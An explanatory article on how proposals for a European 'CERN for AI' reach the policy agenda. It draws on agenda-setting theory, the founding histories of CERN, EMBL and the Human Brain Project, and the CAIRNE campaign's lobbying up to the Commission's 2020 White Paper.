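# How proposals for international public AI research institutions reach the policy agenda

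## What is being proposed, and when is a proposal on the policy agenda?

An international public AI research institution is a body that several governments own or fund and that does research on artificial intelligence (AI) or gives researchers the means to do it. Scientists, think tanks and some politicians have been asking governments to found one since 2017. They often call it a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva. The best-documented campaign is European.

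Members of the European Parliament were calling for a central AI facility by 2021, and in July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does. But Rüland (2025), in *We Need a CERN for AI*, followed the proposal from 2017 to mid-2024 through documents and interviews with 19 people, and found that policymakers in Brussels had discussed it for years without taking it up for decision. Making a decision is harder than praising an idea in speeches, because it requires a budget, a legal form, usually a site, and the consent of people who stand to lose by it.

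Governments have acted since then. In November 2025 the Commission opened a pilot of RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), which it calls a "virtual institute". On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a laboratory that is to combine public computing capacity with private investment (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). Whether either initiative is what people were asking for depends on the proposal.

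### CERN, compute and the companies

Twelve European states founded CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, by treaty in 1954. It builds and runs particle accelerators, machines that speed particles up to nearly the speed of light and collide them so that physicists can study what matter is made of. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider, fills a circular tunnel 27 kilometres long. No university could pay for such a machine, so the member states fund it jointly, and thousands of physicists from universities elsewhere come to use it. CERN's members run it under their own treaty, and it is not part of the EU.

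In AI, the expensive shared machine would be a very large computer. Training and running AI models takes processing power, called "compute", which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Training one of the most capable models of the day ("frontier AI") uses many thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Companies now do most of this work because they can raise money from investors against future sales and pay salaries that universities cannot match. An academic group may study a finished model if the company gives it access, but it can rarely train a comparable one.

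These proposals respond to two complaints, that scientists lack computing power and that companies choose which questions anyone works on. Gary Marcus, then a professor of psychology at New York University, made both in 2017, arguing that academic laboratories were too small for the grander projects and that industrial ones worked on problems that were too narrow. More computing time would address only the first complaint, which is one reason why people who all call for a "CERN for AI" want such different things.

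### Five kinds of institution

The proposals fall into five kinds:

- a central laboratory, with researchers and machines on one site, such as the facility that members of the European Parliament asked for in 2021;
- a hub and network, in which one central site supports research groups in many places, such as the hub that CAIRNE (the Confederation of Laboratories for AI Research in Europe, the longest-standing advocate of a CERN for AI) has promoted since 2018;
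- a scheme that gives scientists compute and leaves them in their own institutes, which is a large part of what RAISE is for;
- a public developer of frontier models, to which EFAI comes closest;
- a laboratory for AI safety, such as the one that the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wants Europe to build in order to make AI systems reliable and safe.

Real proposals mix these categories. The Centre for Future Generations puts safety first but also promises European models and better defences against cyberattacks, so its plan belongs partly with the frontier developers. It is debatable how public EFAI is. It will begin work in the second quarter of 2027 with over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the private commitments alone at €800 million over five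 years. The public side contributes computing time, so the laboratory's public share depends on what one thinks that time is worth.

### The EU bodies

Most European advocates have taken their case to the European Union, where no single office can approve a proposal. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and manages the funding programmes. Its departments, called directorates-general (DGs), include DG CONNECT, which handles digital policy, and DG Research and Innovation. Under the Commission of 2019 to 2024, both considered AI part of their remit, and they disagreed about it. Rüland's interviews suggest that DG Research and Innovation favoured publicly funded infrastructure for AI in science, while DG CONNECT wanted member states and especially companies to share the cost.

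The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, have to agree on most EU laws and on the yearly budget. The similarly named European Council is a separate body, where heads of state and government set the EU's general direction but do not pass laws.

The EU funds research mainly through Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, which spreads grants over many projects in all member states. It provides supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint undertaking in which the EU and participating countries buy and run them. The EU has also begun to seek private money for larger computing sites, and in July 2026 it invited bids for seven "AI gigafactories" (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026).

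### The informal and the formal agenda

Policymakers can attend to only a few of the issues that people bring to them. *Agenda-setting*, a 2011 textbook chapter on the EU, defines the political agenda as the set of issues that get policymakers' serious attention. Scholars distinguish the informal agenda, the issues that policymakers are discussing but have not committed to decide, from the formal agenda, the issues that they have taken up for decision.

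In the EU, official documents help outsiders tell which of the two agendas an issue is on. An issue typically starts in conversations among officials, experts and journalists. The Commission may then make it an official priority for the year by including it in its annual work programme, and convene a group of experts. It may publish a Green Paper (a discussion of options), then a White Paper (specific ideas for action), and finally a proposal. Once the Council and the Parliament schedule that proposal, the issue is firmly on the decision agenda.

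Obesity went through most of these steps. The Commission listed it in its work programme in January 2005, then issued a Green Paper that December and a White Paper in May 2007, but this produced only voluntary commitments, not binding law. A mention in a White Paper is therefore weak evidence that a proposed institution will be built. The Commission's February 2020 White Paper on AI called for a single "lighthouse" research centre, and no such centre followed.

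The Commission, the Parliament, the Council and every national government each have their own agenda, so a group of governments can agree on a laboratory among themselves while the idea is making no progress in the EU's ordinary procedure. EFAI, an initiative of seven countries rather than all twenty-seven EU members, seems to have come about in a similar way.

### Four stages and two routes

In 1976 the political scientists Roger Cobb, Jennie-Keith Ross and Marc Howard Ross divided an issue's progress into four stages: someone raises it (initiation), its supporters turn it into particular demands (specification), they carry it beyond the group that started it (expansion), and decision-makers put it on the formal agenda (entrance). Real cases skip stages and return to earlier ones, as Rüland concedes, but the stages make it possible to identify where a proposal stalled.

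*Crashing and Creeping*, by Princen and Rhinard, describes two routes through these stages in the EU. Political leaders can start an issue from above, usually because an event has alarmed them, or experts and officials can start it from below and work their way up. The leaders' route is fast, but the European Council normally settles only the broad outline and leaves the details to others. After the anthrax attacks in the United States in 2001, European leaders met in Ghent and issued a forceful but general call for EU action against bioterrorism. Separate units for public health, policing and civil protection then had to specify what that meant, and each understood the problem differently. The risk is that leaders turn to other issues before anyone has finished the details.

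The experts' route is slow, and its risk comes late. Once specialists have agreed on a plan among themselves, people outside the group may oppose it or want to use it for other purposes.

This partly explains how an idea can have support from political leaders and still make no progress. Praise from a head of government is a strong form of initiation, but it does nothing for specification and may even delay it, because people can keep supporting a laboratory that no one has described.

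### Winning attention and showing that the EU should act

Sebastiaan Princen argues that anyone who wants to put an issue on the EU's agenda must win attention for it and show that the EU is the right place to deal with it. Both tasks depend on framing, which means presenting an issue so that a chosen aspect of it shapes how people judge it.

Princen distinguishes two strategies for winning attention. Advocates can use "big words" and tie the issue to the EU's values or declared priorities, as the Élysée did when it presented EFAI as research into "sovereign" AI, meaning AI for which Europe need not depend on others. Or they can take "small steps", stressing technical aspects and building support gradually. It is hard to get a laboratory that costs billions onto the agenda by small steps, but the strategy might work for a network that begins with shared data and grows.

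Many campaigns have struggled with the other task. In the 1980s and 1990s the Commission wanted to act against smoking but had almost no power over health. Princen and Rhinard report that it therefore presented tobacco rules as a matter of free trade between member states, which worked until it proposed to ban tobacco advertising. Germany challenged the ban at the European Court of Justice, which annulled it in 2000 because it was not convinced that a full ban would help trade. Advocates of an AI laboratory are in a better position because the treaties allow the EU to fund and organise research. They still have to explain why Europe should have a joint institution when its countries already run dozens of their own.

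How a proposal is framed also affects which officials take charge of it. When DG Health and Consumer Protection drafted an ambitious alcohol policy, the drinks industry turned to departments that treated alcohol as an ordinary product, a tactic political scientists call venue shopping. In October 2006 the Commission published a much milder version. An AI laboratory framed as a service to science suits DG Research and Innovation, while one framed as industrial policy suits DG CONNECT, so the initial framing may determine which department drafts the plan.

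*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) cites research by Schiff on the United States Congress, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced legislators when it concerned the economy but not when it concerned ethics. If European politicians behave similarly, which is not certain, presenting a laboratory as a way to improve competitiveness will win their support more easily than presenting it as a way to improve safety.

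### Lobbying

Advocates have to communicate their frames to others. They can lobby directly, by approaching officials and legislators themselves, or indirectly, through the media, other organisations and the public. The table follows Rüland's overview of the usual tactics.

| Strategy | Whom advocates approach | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, administrative | Civil servants | Contacting officials, answering requests for comment, taking part in public consultations |
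| Direct, parliamentary | Legislators | Contacting committees and individual members |
| Indirect, media | Journalists and their readers | Giving interviews, issuing press releases, writing opinion pieces |
| Indirect, mobilisation | Other organisations and the public | Holding public meetings, publishing open letters and petitions |

Researchers disagree about which of these works best in Brussels. The textbook view is that public opinion influences EU officials less than it influences national politicians, so patient work inside the institutions is more effective than public pressure. But Stevens, in *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, finds that citizen groups are more likely than business to get issues onto the agenda or keep them off it, and that media attention widens their lead. Scientists' associations probably resemble citizen groups more than companies in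 this respect. They also have a practical reason to prefer newspapers, because a professor can write an opinion piece in an evening but cannot spend every week in Brussels.

### Kingdon's three streams

The most widely used explanation of why a proposal suddenly advances after years without progress comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. In 1984 he described policymaking as three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that government should solve. In the policy stream, experts work out solutions, often long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from interest groups and shifts in the public mood.

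Occasionally the three streams come together and open a policy window, a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of success. A shock or a new Commission looking for priorities can open one. Policy entrepreneurs, people who invest their time and reputation in a proposal, try to have a solution ready to attach to whatever problem is in the news. This timing is hard for advocates because, as Kingdon points out, there is seldom time to work out a solution once the window is open.

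A shock does not open a policy window on its own. Signé cites Birkland's finding that much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use the event. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 alarmed Commission officials, but more than a year later a CERN for AI was still not up for decision.

Later scholars noticed that Kingdon's model only explains how issues reach the agenda, and many that do still fail. Herweg and colleagues, whose work Signé also reviews, therefore split the window in two. In the agenda window, a problem and a solution come together in a proposal. In the decision window, politicians bargain over whether to adopt it, and vetoes and party numbers affect the outcome. Øvald has since amended this account, arguing that the agenda window often produces only a commitment to do something, and that the bargaining that follows needs people who are good at building coalitions, who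 may not be the people who had the idea. On that reading, von der Leyen's words of July 2024 were at most a commitment, and money and design still had to be negotiated.

DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who use Kingdon's model themselves, complain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that scholars use its terms in different senses. They counted 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cite the model, of which only 334 stated in their abstracts that they applied it. It is also easy to explain any success or failure afterwards by saying that the policy window was open or closed, so Kingdon's streams are more useful as a list of things to look for than as a forecast.

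### An invented example

Suppose a chemist in Lisbon complains at a conference that university groups cannot train AI models to predict how new drugs behave in the body, and suggests that Europe build a common laboratory to train them. This stage is called initiation, and most ideas get no further.

She and two colleagues then write a plan for one site with 300 staff, €150 million a year from the EU budget, and models that anyone may use. This step, specification, has already lost them supporters, since several groups that liked the idea at the conference had imagined the money going to their own departments. To get attention, they write in grand terms about Europe's dependence on foreign companies for its medicines. They argue that the EU is the right body to act because no single country has enough laboratory data to train the models.

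During expansion, the laboratory's proponents win over two learned societies, a patients' association and a drug company. They publish an open letter. A member of the European Parliament puts a question to the Commission, and a prime minister praises the plan in a speech. The proposal is now on the informal agenda, where it can stay for years. DG Research and Innovation likes it, and DG CONNECT asks what the companies will pay. Four governments offer to host the laboratory, but each requires the other three to withdraw their offers.

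Then an infection that resists every known drug spreads through hospitals in several countries, just as a new Commission takes office. The infection dominates the news, the new commissioners need something to announce, and the chemist's plan is ready, with its costs worked out. The Commission puts the laboratory into its annual work programme, asks an expert group for advice and drafts a proposal, which the Council and the Parliament schedule for debate. The laboratory has now reached the formal agenda, which is the stage called entrance. Ministers may still vote it down or, if they cannot agree on the site, keep the name but spend the money on computing time for existing laboratories.

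## How did scientists get governments to build CERN and other shared laboratories?

CERN went from a first public appeal in December 1949 to a treaty in force in September 1954. In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, Kowarski (1961) explains that this happened because physicists were looking for a way to pay for large machines when statesmen were looking for joint ventures that would make European unity visible. Lew Kowarski had led one of CERN's planning groups, so this is an insider's account, but it dates nearly every event.

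By 1947 a new accelerator in California was producing discoveries, and no European country would pay for a rival on its own. Some physicists had learned to work with diplomats while advising the United Nations on the control of atomic energy. One of those diplomats, François de Rose of France, recalls in the CERN Courier touring Europe's main research centres in early 1950 with Francis Perrin, the French high commissioner for atomic energy. Edoardo Amaldi in Italy, Niels Bohr in Copenhagen and Paul Scherrer in Switzerland liked the idea of pooling resources, but de Rose and Perrin found less enthusiasm in other capitals.

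### Lausanne and Florence

On 9 December 1949 Raoul Dautry, the administrator of France's atomic energy commission, read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie at the European Cultural Conference in Lausanne. De Broglie proposed a laboratory that several European states would fund together to do work too large for any one of them. As a precedent he cited the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris. He did not say what the laboratory should study. Nuclear physics came up in Dautry's own speech and in the conference's resolution, but not in de Broglie's message. In agenda-setting terms, de Broglie initiated the proposal but specified almost none of it, leaving the planning to others.

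The project was hard to specify because governments were eager to spend money on atomic energy but kept secrets about it from one another. According to Kowarski, physicists had found a solution by June 1950. They would ask for a laboratory for high-energy physics, which was close enough to atomic energy to share its appeal but did not involve uranium fission.

Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate, took the idea to the general conference of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, in Florence. On 7 June 1950 he proposed a nuclear physics laboratory with a cyclotron (a type of particle accelerator) as the first of several research centres, The New York Times reported in *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (1950). The conference passed a broader resolution, which named no field and authorised UNESCO's director-general to help set up regional laboratories wherever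 one country's effort would not be enough.

The historian John Krige argues in Physics Today (2004) that Rabi's speech mattered because the US State Department had authorised it, so European physicists could assume that Washington would not obstruct them. American policy was to rebuild West Germany inside European institutions that would also restrain it. A month before the speech, France had announced the Schuman Plan, which put coal and steel production under common control, and a physics laboratory with German members suited both policies. Rabi insisted that the laboratory must not have a reactor, because he expected each country's atomic interests, and its wish for a privileged relationship with the Americans, to divide the members.

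Schopper (2005), a former head of CERN, replied in *Cern's Early History Revisited* that Rabi had essentially summed up earlier efforts. That is probably true of the idea, but Rabi also brought American consent and gave a UNESCO official the authority to act through the resolution.

### Auger's consultants

The official was Pierre Auger, a French physicist who directed natural sciences at UNESCO. He had a mandate but hardly any money. At a meeting in Geneva in December 1950, participants agreed on building a large accelerator, and the Italian government pledged some money. France and Belgium soon followed, and the pledges, about $10,000 in total, were enough for Auger to begin.

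Auger, with Amaldi's help, chose consultants who served in a personal capacity and reported to him, instead of taking the usual next step of asking governments to appoint delegates. The consultants came from eight countries and first met in May 1951. Their main aim was an accelerator second to none in the world, but at first they wanted governments to pay only for a provisional organisation, which would spend $200,000 to $250,000 over 12 to 18 months on plans and estimates. They expected this to lead governments almost imperceptibly into larger commitments. Their approach combined the two strategies that Princen distinguishes, using big words to describe the accelerator and small steps to get it funded.

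Auger, an official, fits the description of a policy entrepreneur well. When governments met in December 1951 to discuss the laboratory, they had a complete agenda that his consultants had written.

### Bohr and Kramers object

Auger had presented the plan as having the support of Bohr, the most famous physicist in Europe. Yet he invited neither Bohr nor Bohr's Danish colleagues to the Geneva meeting, and he left Denmark out again when he gathered his consultants. He later explained that Bohr was too important to trouble with preliminaries. Rasmussen, in *Det danske engagement i CERN 1950-70*, a 2002 thesis based on Danish archives, doubts that this excuses the second omission.

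Bohr's main ally was Hendrik Kramers, the Dutch president of the international physicists' union. Kramers feared that a giant laboratory would burden national research and that young physicists would gain little from it. In the summer of 1951 the two men told Auger that starting with a machine as large as the American ones was unrealistic. By the end of August Kramers was also objecting to the cost, about twice UNESCO's annual budget, and wanted the project to grow out of an existing institute, by which he meant Bohr's.

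On 26 October Bohr wrote to Auger and proposed a different order of work. A committee attached to an existing institute would first study what European nuclear physics needed and decide which instruments to build, and no one would approach governments until it had done so.

Auger's circle thought Bohr's institute was too cramped and Bohr himself possibly too old, and they complained about the Danish weather. More seriously, they worried that choosing Copenhagen would win over the Dutch and the British but put off the French and the Italians. So they kept the big machine in their plan but made two concessions. They would first build a smaller accelerator that could be running soon, although Kowarski dates this idea to the consultants' first meeting, before Bohr had complained. They would also divide the planning among groups in several countries so that no single institute controlled it.

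The quarrel continued when government delegates met in Paris on 17 December 1951. Denmark, Sweden, Britain and the Netherlands opposed France, Italy, Belgium and Switzerland, and on the first day the conference looked likely to fail. The Dutch delegation, which did not include Kramers, proposed the compromise. Three groups would plan the large accelerator, the small accelerator and the organisation of the laboratory, and a fourth, in Copenhagen, would work on theory. Physicists could meanwhile use existing machines in Liverpool and Uppsala.

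The Danes went home believing that Bohr's group would start first and guide the other three. They lost that point at a second session in Geneva in February 1952. Britain had announced the day before that it would not join, the Dutch had come to support Auger's plan, and Denmark had little left to bargain with. Denmark still signed; its delegates had already advised their government to join with or without their amendments. The theory group did stay in Copenhagen until 1957.

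### How governments committed themselves

On 15 February 1952, representatives of eleven governments signed an agreement to set up a provisional council. The agreement required so little money that enough governments ratified it within three months for the council to meet in May.

The small sum involved made it easier for Denmark to support the agreement. Its government offered $8,000 in cash, which stayed in a Copenhagen bank account to pay for Bohr's group. Rasmussen found that ministries already expected the laboratory itself to cost Denmark about a million kroner a year for five years. The foreign minister left this figure out when he presented the agreement to parliament, though he said that no government could go further until it had secured the funds. Only the Communists opposed the agreement.

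The public had little part in this. Almost all the lobbying was direct, among people who knew one another. Danish newspapers learned of the plan in December 1951 from a Reuters telegram, and one of them promptly asked for the laboratory to be built as far from Copenhagen as possible, arguing that its name alone would attract bombers. Danish scientists and officials had agreed not to put the question of a site to the city council because they feared the Communists would make an issue of it.

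The council chose Geneva as the site on 4 October 1952, over Copenhagen, Arnhem and Longjumeau, near Paris. When local opposition appeared, the laboratory's supporters had to campaign, and over 70 per cent of voters backed them in a referendum.

Britain had more experience building accelerators than any other European country but was still only an observer. *Sir John Adams* (2011), a study of the engineer who later led the building of CERN's large accelerator, describes how Amaldi and the British physicist John Cockcroft won over Ben Lockspeiser, head of the government's research department. They also had to persuade Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, to withdraw his objections. Amaldi visited London in December 1952. A month later Lockspeiser had a leading role in drafting the permanent convention and dividing up the costs, which the planners soon estimated at 130 million Swiss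 francs over seven years.

Twelve states signed the convention on 1 July 1953. Ratification took another fifteen months, during which the provisional organisation hired staff and had buildings designed. Excavation began outside Geneva in May 1954, before anyone had confirmed CERN's legal powers. If ratification had failed, the work would have been wasted. When the convention took effect on 29 September 1954, CERN already had 120 employees and had spent about 3.7 million francs.

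### An image of unity and a fit with policy

Rüland takes two conditions for success from the standard history of these years, by Armin Hermann, John Krige, Ulrike Mersits and Dominique Pestre (1987). Scientists must be able to "project an image of unity", and their project must fit governments' main policies, or at least not conflict with them, however good the science is.

The physicists were openly divided at the conference where governments first discussed the plan for CERN. They reached agreement by making concessions to the objectors. Bohr, who was among them, got a research group, a conference and a share of the budget. The objectors also had a reason to stop arguing, because they would rather join a laboratory they disliked than be left out.

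The second condition closely fits the evidence about Rabi, the Schuman Plan and West Germany, but it is hard to test on CERN alone. A historian can nearly always find some policy that an approved project suited, and CERN's history provides no evidence about laboratories that suited policy equally well but were never built.

Kowarski's own explanation is more about method. He credits a specific and very ambitious goal, the involvement of scientists at every stage of planning, and the decision to start work cheaply before the legal arrangements were complete. He was one of those scientists, so he may overstate their role. But the specific goal probably did help, since Bohr's procedure would have delayed the choice of machine until after a long study, and it is hard to imagine governments moving as fast for a committee.

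### The biologists' CERN

In 1963 a group of molecular biologists, who study life at the level of molecules such as proteins and DNA, met in Geneva and then at Ravello in Italy. CERN's director-general, Victor Weisskopf, hosted them in Geneva. According to the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), they agreed that ambitious young scientists were leaving for the United States and that European universities kept the branches of biology too far apart. Their field did not need a giant machine, but they wanted a central laboratory and a network offering fellowships and courses. They founded EMBO in 1964 to get both.

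The biologists also modelled their laboratory's name on CERN's, calling it CERB (Conseil Européen de la Recherche Biologique) in early documents. The historian Francesco Cassata, in an interview with EMBO (2024), says that physics stood for modernity and received lavish state support, while many traditional biologists still doubted the value of the new field.

*Between CERN and Cold Spring Harbor* (Cassata, 2026) reports that John Kendrew, the Cambridge crystallographer who led the group, argued that biology's equivalent of a large machine was a collection of techniques and talents, each affordable by itself but together beyond the means of most countries. His five-page plan listed fourteen research groups without describing them, and asked for at least 150 scientists, $5 million to start and $2 million a year.

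The biologists pursued the network first and postponed the laboratory. Cassata (2024), in *A "heavy hammer to crack a small nut"?*, reconstructs the negotiations that led in 1969 to the European Molecular Biology Conference, an intergovernmental body to fund EMBO's programme. Even this modest agreement was delayed for months when West Germany asked for German to be an official language and Italy and Greece then wanted the same for theirs. But the Conference gave the biologists regular meetings with governments, money to study the proposed laboratory, and a legal model for the laboratory's treaty.

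The proposal for the laboratory itself had met resistance at first. In April 1967 France and Italy supported Kendrew's plan, while Britain, Sweden and West Germany called it premature and short on detail. National interests influenced both sides. France wanted the laboratory near Nice. British officials wanted to delay a decision until governments had settled the cost and site of CERN's next accelerator, and suggested a "split lab" that would link existing institutes in Cambridge, Paris and West Germany.

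Kendrew's group responded by rewriting the plan with its critics. Raymond Appleyard, who had been among the most vocal opponents of a single central laboratory, wrote the first new draft, which described the laboratory as one part of a wider network. Others wanted the plan to emphasise equipment. The German chemist Manfred Eigen warned that governments would not pay merely for scientists to exchange ideas, and Rodney Porter of Oxford thought the need for large, expensive instruments was the only overwhelming argument for a laboratory. By 1970 a second version of the plan focused on advanced instruments and computing, an emphasis that came from British and German scientists. Ten countries signed the treaty for the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in May 1973, and it took effect in 1974. The laboratory was set up in Heidelberg.

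Rüland, in *How to lobby for large international science projects*, concludes that a field without big instruments can use CERN's name if its advocates combine the attraction of a centre with the efficiency of a network. The biologists presented the laboratory and the network as complementary stages of one plan, so people who mainly wanted fellowships had less reason to oppose the laboratory. But Cassata's later study suggests that this was not enough. Governments agreed only after the proposal included some of the heavy equipment that the comparison with CERN implied.

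### The Human Brain Project

The European Commission chose the Human Brain Project through a competition in January 2013. It had invited scientists to propose "flagships", research programmes worth up to €1 billion each over ten years, and paid six finalists to develop their plans. It then picked two with advice from outside experts. The Human Brain Project, led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram in Lausanne, promised to simulate the human brain on supercomputers. The other winner was a project on graphene, a form of carbon a single atom thick.

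A bold plan can win this kind of competition without anyone checking whether the rest of the field wants it. In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, and hundreds more added their names. The signatories considered the project's approach too narrow and its management opaque. They were also angry that its leaders had dropped much of cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from the core of the next phase. They asked for an independent review and threatened to boycott the project if they did not get one.

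A mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, agreed with much of this in March 2015. The project replaced its three-person executive committee with a larger board and brought cognitive neuroscience back. Over the following years it moved away from simulating a whole brain and towards shared data and computing tools. These tools continued under the name EBRAINS after the project ended in 2023.

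The neuroscientists' complaint resembled Kramers's objection to CERN, that one enormous project would crowd out other people's work. Auger had to deal with that objection before any government would sign, whereas the Commission heard it eighteen months after announcing the winner. Scientists can evidently win a large budget even when their field is divided, but they may then have to redesign the project while running it.

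### What carries over to AI

Researchers can spread AI computing over many sites, and they disagree about whether a CERN for AI needs a centre. The molecular biologists' experience shows that a shared laboratory is possible without one indispensable machine, but that not having one can delay it by years and that governments will keep asking what the money buys.

Neither CERN nor the biology laboratory faced commercial competitors like today's AI companies. CERN's founders envied the machines at publicly funded American laboratories, and no company was making large profits from particle collisions. These cases therefore don't show whether governments will keep funding a public laboratory when companies can outbid it for staff and chips.

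The choice of field is a closer parallel, but it isn't encouraging. CERN's founders picked a kind of physics that countries could share because it had no direct industrial or military use, and they kept reactors out. Frontier AI has both industrial and military uses, so a joint developer of frontier models looks more like the reactor that Rabi ruled out than the accelerator he proposed. The seven countries behind EFAI have decided to build one anyway. Their shared dependence on foreign companies may hold them together better than atomic energy would have held countries together in 1950, or their national interests may conflict once there are valuable results to divide.

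CERN is a weaker precedent for EU action than its name suggests, because it is independent of the EU. Its founders included Britain, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, and it did not cooperate with the European Communities during the Cold War (Shells and Pebbles, *CERN*, 2025). The biology laboratory also has its own treaty, and its founding members included Israel. The Human Brain Project, by contrast, came out of the EU's research programme.

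The hardest difference to overcome may be how quickly AI changes. CERN finished its large accelerator in November 1959, almost ten years after the Lausanne conference, and the machine was still among the best in the world. An AI laboratory that took as long would open with a plan written for obsolete computers and models.

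## How did European researchers campaign for a CERN for AI, and why did they stall?

Between 2017 and early 2024, a small group of computer scientists got the idea of a CERN for AI into a European Commission White Paper, a debate in the European Parliament and several national newspapers. The Commission did not take it up for decision, mainly because many other AI researchers opposed it. Rüland, who wrote the fullest account of the campaign, used process tracing, a method of reconstructing the events that led to an outcome and checking each link against the evidence.

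Rüland started with newspaper articles and documents in which advocates made their case, then searched a press database for any she had missed. Between October 2023 and February 2024 she interviewed 19 people and spoke informally to two more. Advocates answered her requests more readily than opponents or policymakers did, so she asked interviewees to put her in touch with critics and neutral consultants. This only partly corrected the imbalance. Seven of the 19 belonged to CAIRNE, and three to its main rival, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS). She held only two interviews with Commission departments and none with members of the European Parliament. She also warns that generalising from a single case is hard. Papers that CAIRNE and ELLIS published at the time fill some of the gaps, and in places they complicate her explanation.

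### Two proposals in 2017

Gary Marcus made his proposal in June 2017 at the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations conference in Geneva. TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017) reported that he told the audience AI was "not nearly as close" to human-like intelligence as many people believed. He suggested that thousands of scientists work towards a common goal, as they do at CERN, on problems industry might neglect.

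Marcus repeated the proposal that July in a New York Times article, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, and this time he named a goal of teaching machines to read. A machine that could really read would have to parse sentences, connect them with other knowledge and infer what the writer had left out. Marcus thought each of these tasks would take a university laboratory a lifetime, and that companies would keep to narrower problems such as placing advertisements. He cited OpenAI, which then had about 50 staff, to show how small even the largest open projects were. He was wrong about companies, and OpenAI itself launched ChatGPT five years later.

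Marcus did not use the phrase "CERN for AI", and Rüland found that at first nobody in the United States took up his idea. Philipp Slusallek, a professor of computer graphics at Saarland University in Germany, called for a "CERN for AI" in October 2017 at a conference of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. He had not heard of Marcus's idea. Slusallek had trained as a physicist and had met people from CERN while working on FuturICT, a candidate in the flagship competition that the Human Brain Project won. He was impressed that physicists could agree on a few common objectives and then get funding for them. In January 2018 he complained in an article for the OECD's online forum that AI groups worked in isolation, each with its own methods, infrastructure and data.

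These speeches and articles took few resources and soon had a small effect. In late 2017, the report of a Commission seminar on AI policy mentioned "a type of CERN for AI". Rüland assumes that Slusallek, who attended, suggested it, although the report does not attribute the idea to anyone. The idea was already vague. Marcus wanted a mission with one goal, Slusallek wanted to coordinate a whole field, and the seminar report described a place where experts could discuss the fundamentals of the technology.

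### CAIRNE's hub

Slusallek told a colleague, Holger Hoos, then professor of machine learning at Leiden University, about his idea. Together with Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University, they launched CAIRNE on 18 June 2018 under its original name, CLAIRE. That April, 25 European countries had promised to cooperate on AI, and two weeks later the Commission had published a preliminary strategy. CAIRNE's *About* page gives both as reasons for the launch.

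The founders asked for a network of research centres and a central facility. Not all of them liked the term "CERN for AI", because people associate CERN with a different field and way of working, so they mostly wrote "hub" in the founding document. CAIRNE's *A European Vision for AI* describes a hub with "Google-scale" infrastructure and no permanent scientific staff. Hoos said in *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (Times Higher Education, 2020) that the hub would host up to 800 researchers. They would keep their posts at home and receive large grants for spending part of their time there. He hoped this would reassure governments that feared for their national research.

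CAIRNE began by mobilising supporters. Some 600 researchers and other supporters signed the founding document, and CAIRNE then invited anyone to add their name, including people outside Europe and people with no expertise in AI. According to CAIRNE's *FAQ*, the aim was press coverage, since journalists write about petitions and more signatures make coverage easier to get. Within ninety days, more than 2,100 AI experts had supported the plan.

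The founders also lobbied directly. Starting in 2018, they made sure senior EU officials came to their events. By October 2019 they had collected letters of support from Italy and eight other EU governments. On 15 November, Hoos and Irgens briefed Margrethe Vestager, who was about to take charge of the Commission's digital policy. She had asked for the meeting, according to CAIRNE's *CLAIRE 18 months in*, a December 2019 newsletter.

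The letters were a weaker result than they seemed. CAIRNE described them as a step towards funding from national governments, and said in the same newsletter that two more were nearly finished. It still counted nine letters in its 2023 statements.

### The expert group and the "lighthouse"

In 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI to draft ethics guidelines and, later, recommendations on investment. Slusallek was a member, and CAIRNE counted ten of its supporters in the group. Two members told Rüland that Slusallek raised the CERN for AI several times, which she classes as administrative lobbying. The group could not agree on the idea and left it out of its reports. Some members expected that politicians would never agree on a site, and others saw no need for a central facility in a field like AI.

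The group should have been receptive to CAIRNE. In a position paper, ELLIS complained that the group was biased towards older, rule-based AI, which CAIRNE wanted to support and ELLIS did not. If the group's members could not agree on a CERN for AI, AI researchers in general were unlikely to.

Yet the Commission called for a single "lighthouse centre" of AI research in its White Paper of February 2020. Officials told Rüland that their earlier consultations had shown that most of the AI community preferred a network, and she does not establish who added the single centre to the paper. Slusallek saw it as proof that CAIRNE's lobbying had worked. The briefing for Vestager three months earlier makes that plausible, but Rüland reports no confirmation from inside the Commission. The Commission also hedged by promising in the same White Paper to support several centres of excellence.

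The next day CAIRNE announced in a press release, DFKI's *CLAIRE, the world’s largest network for artificial intelligence research, welcomes new EU plan*, that the Commission had adopted "all key parts" of its vision. (DFKI is the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, where Slusallek is a scientific director.) Within a week Times Higher Education reported that scientists were divided. Daniela Diaconu, the scientific coordinator of ELLIS, said that the label of AI now covered so many different needs that no single organisation could address them all. In March the head of the European University Association wrote that Europe's challenges "do not need a lighthouse", as Research Professional News' *Bright ideas for a digital revolution ‘fall short’, European university leader says* reported. CAIRNE defended the centre in its reply to the public consultation, which AIhub's *CLAIRE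 endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020) summarised that June.

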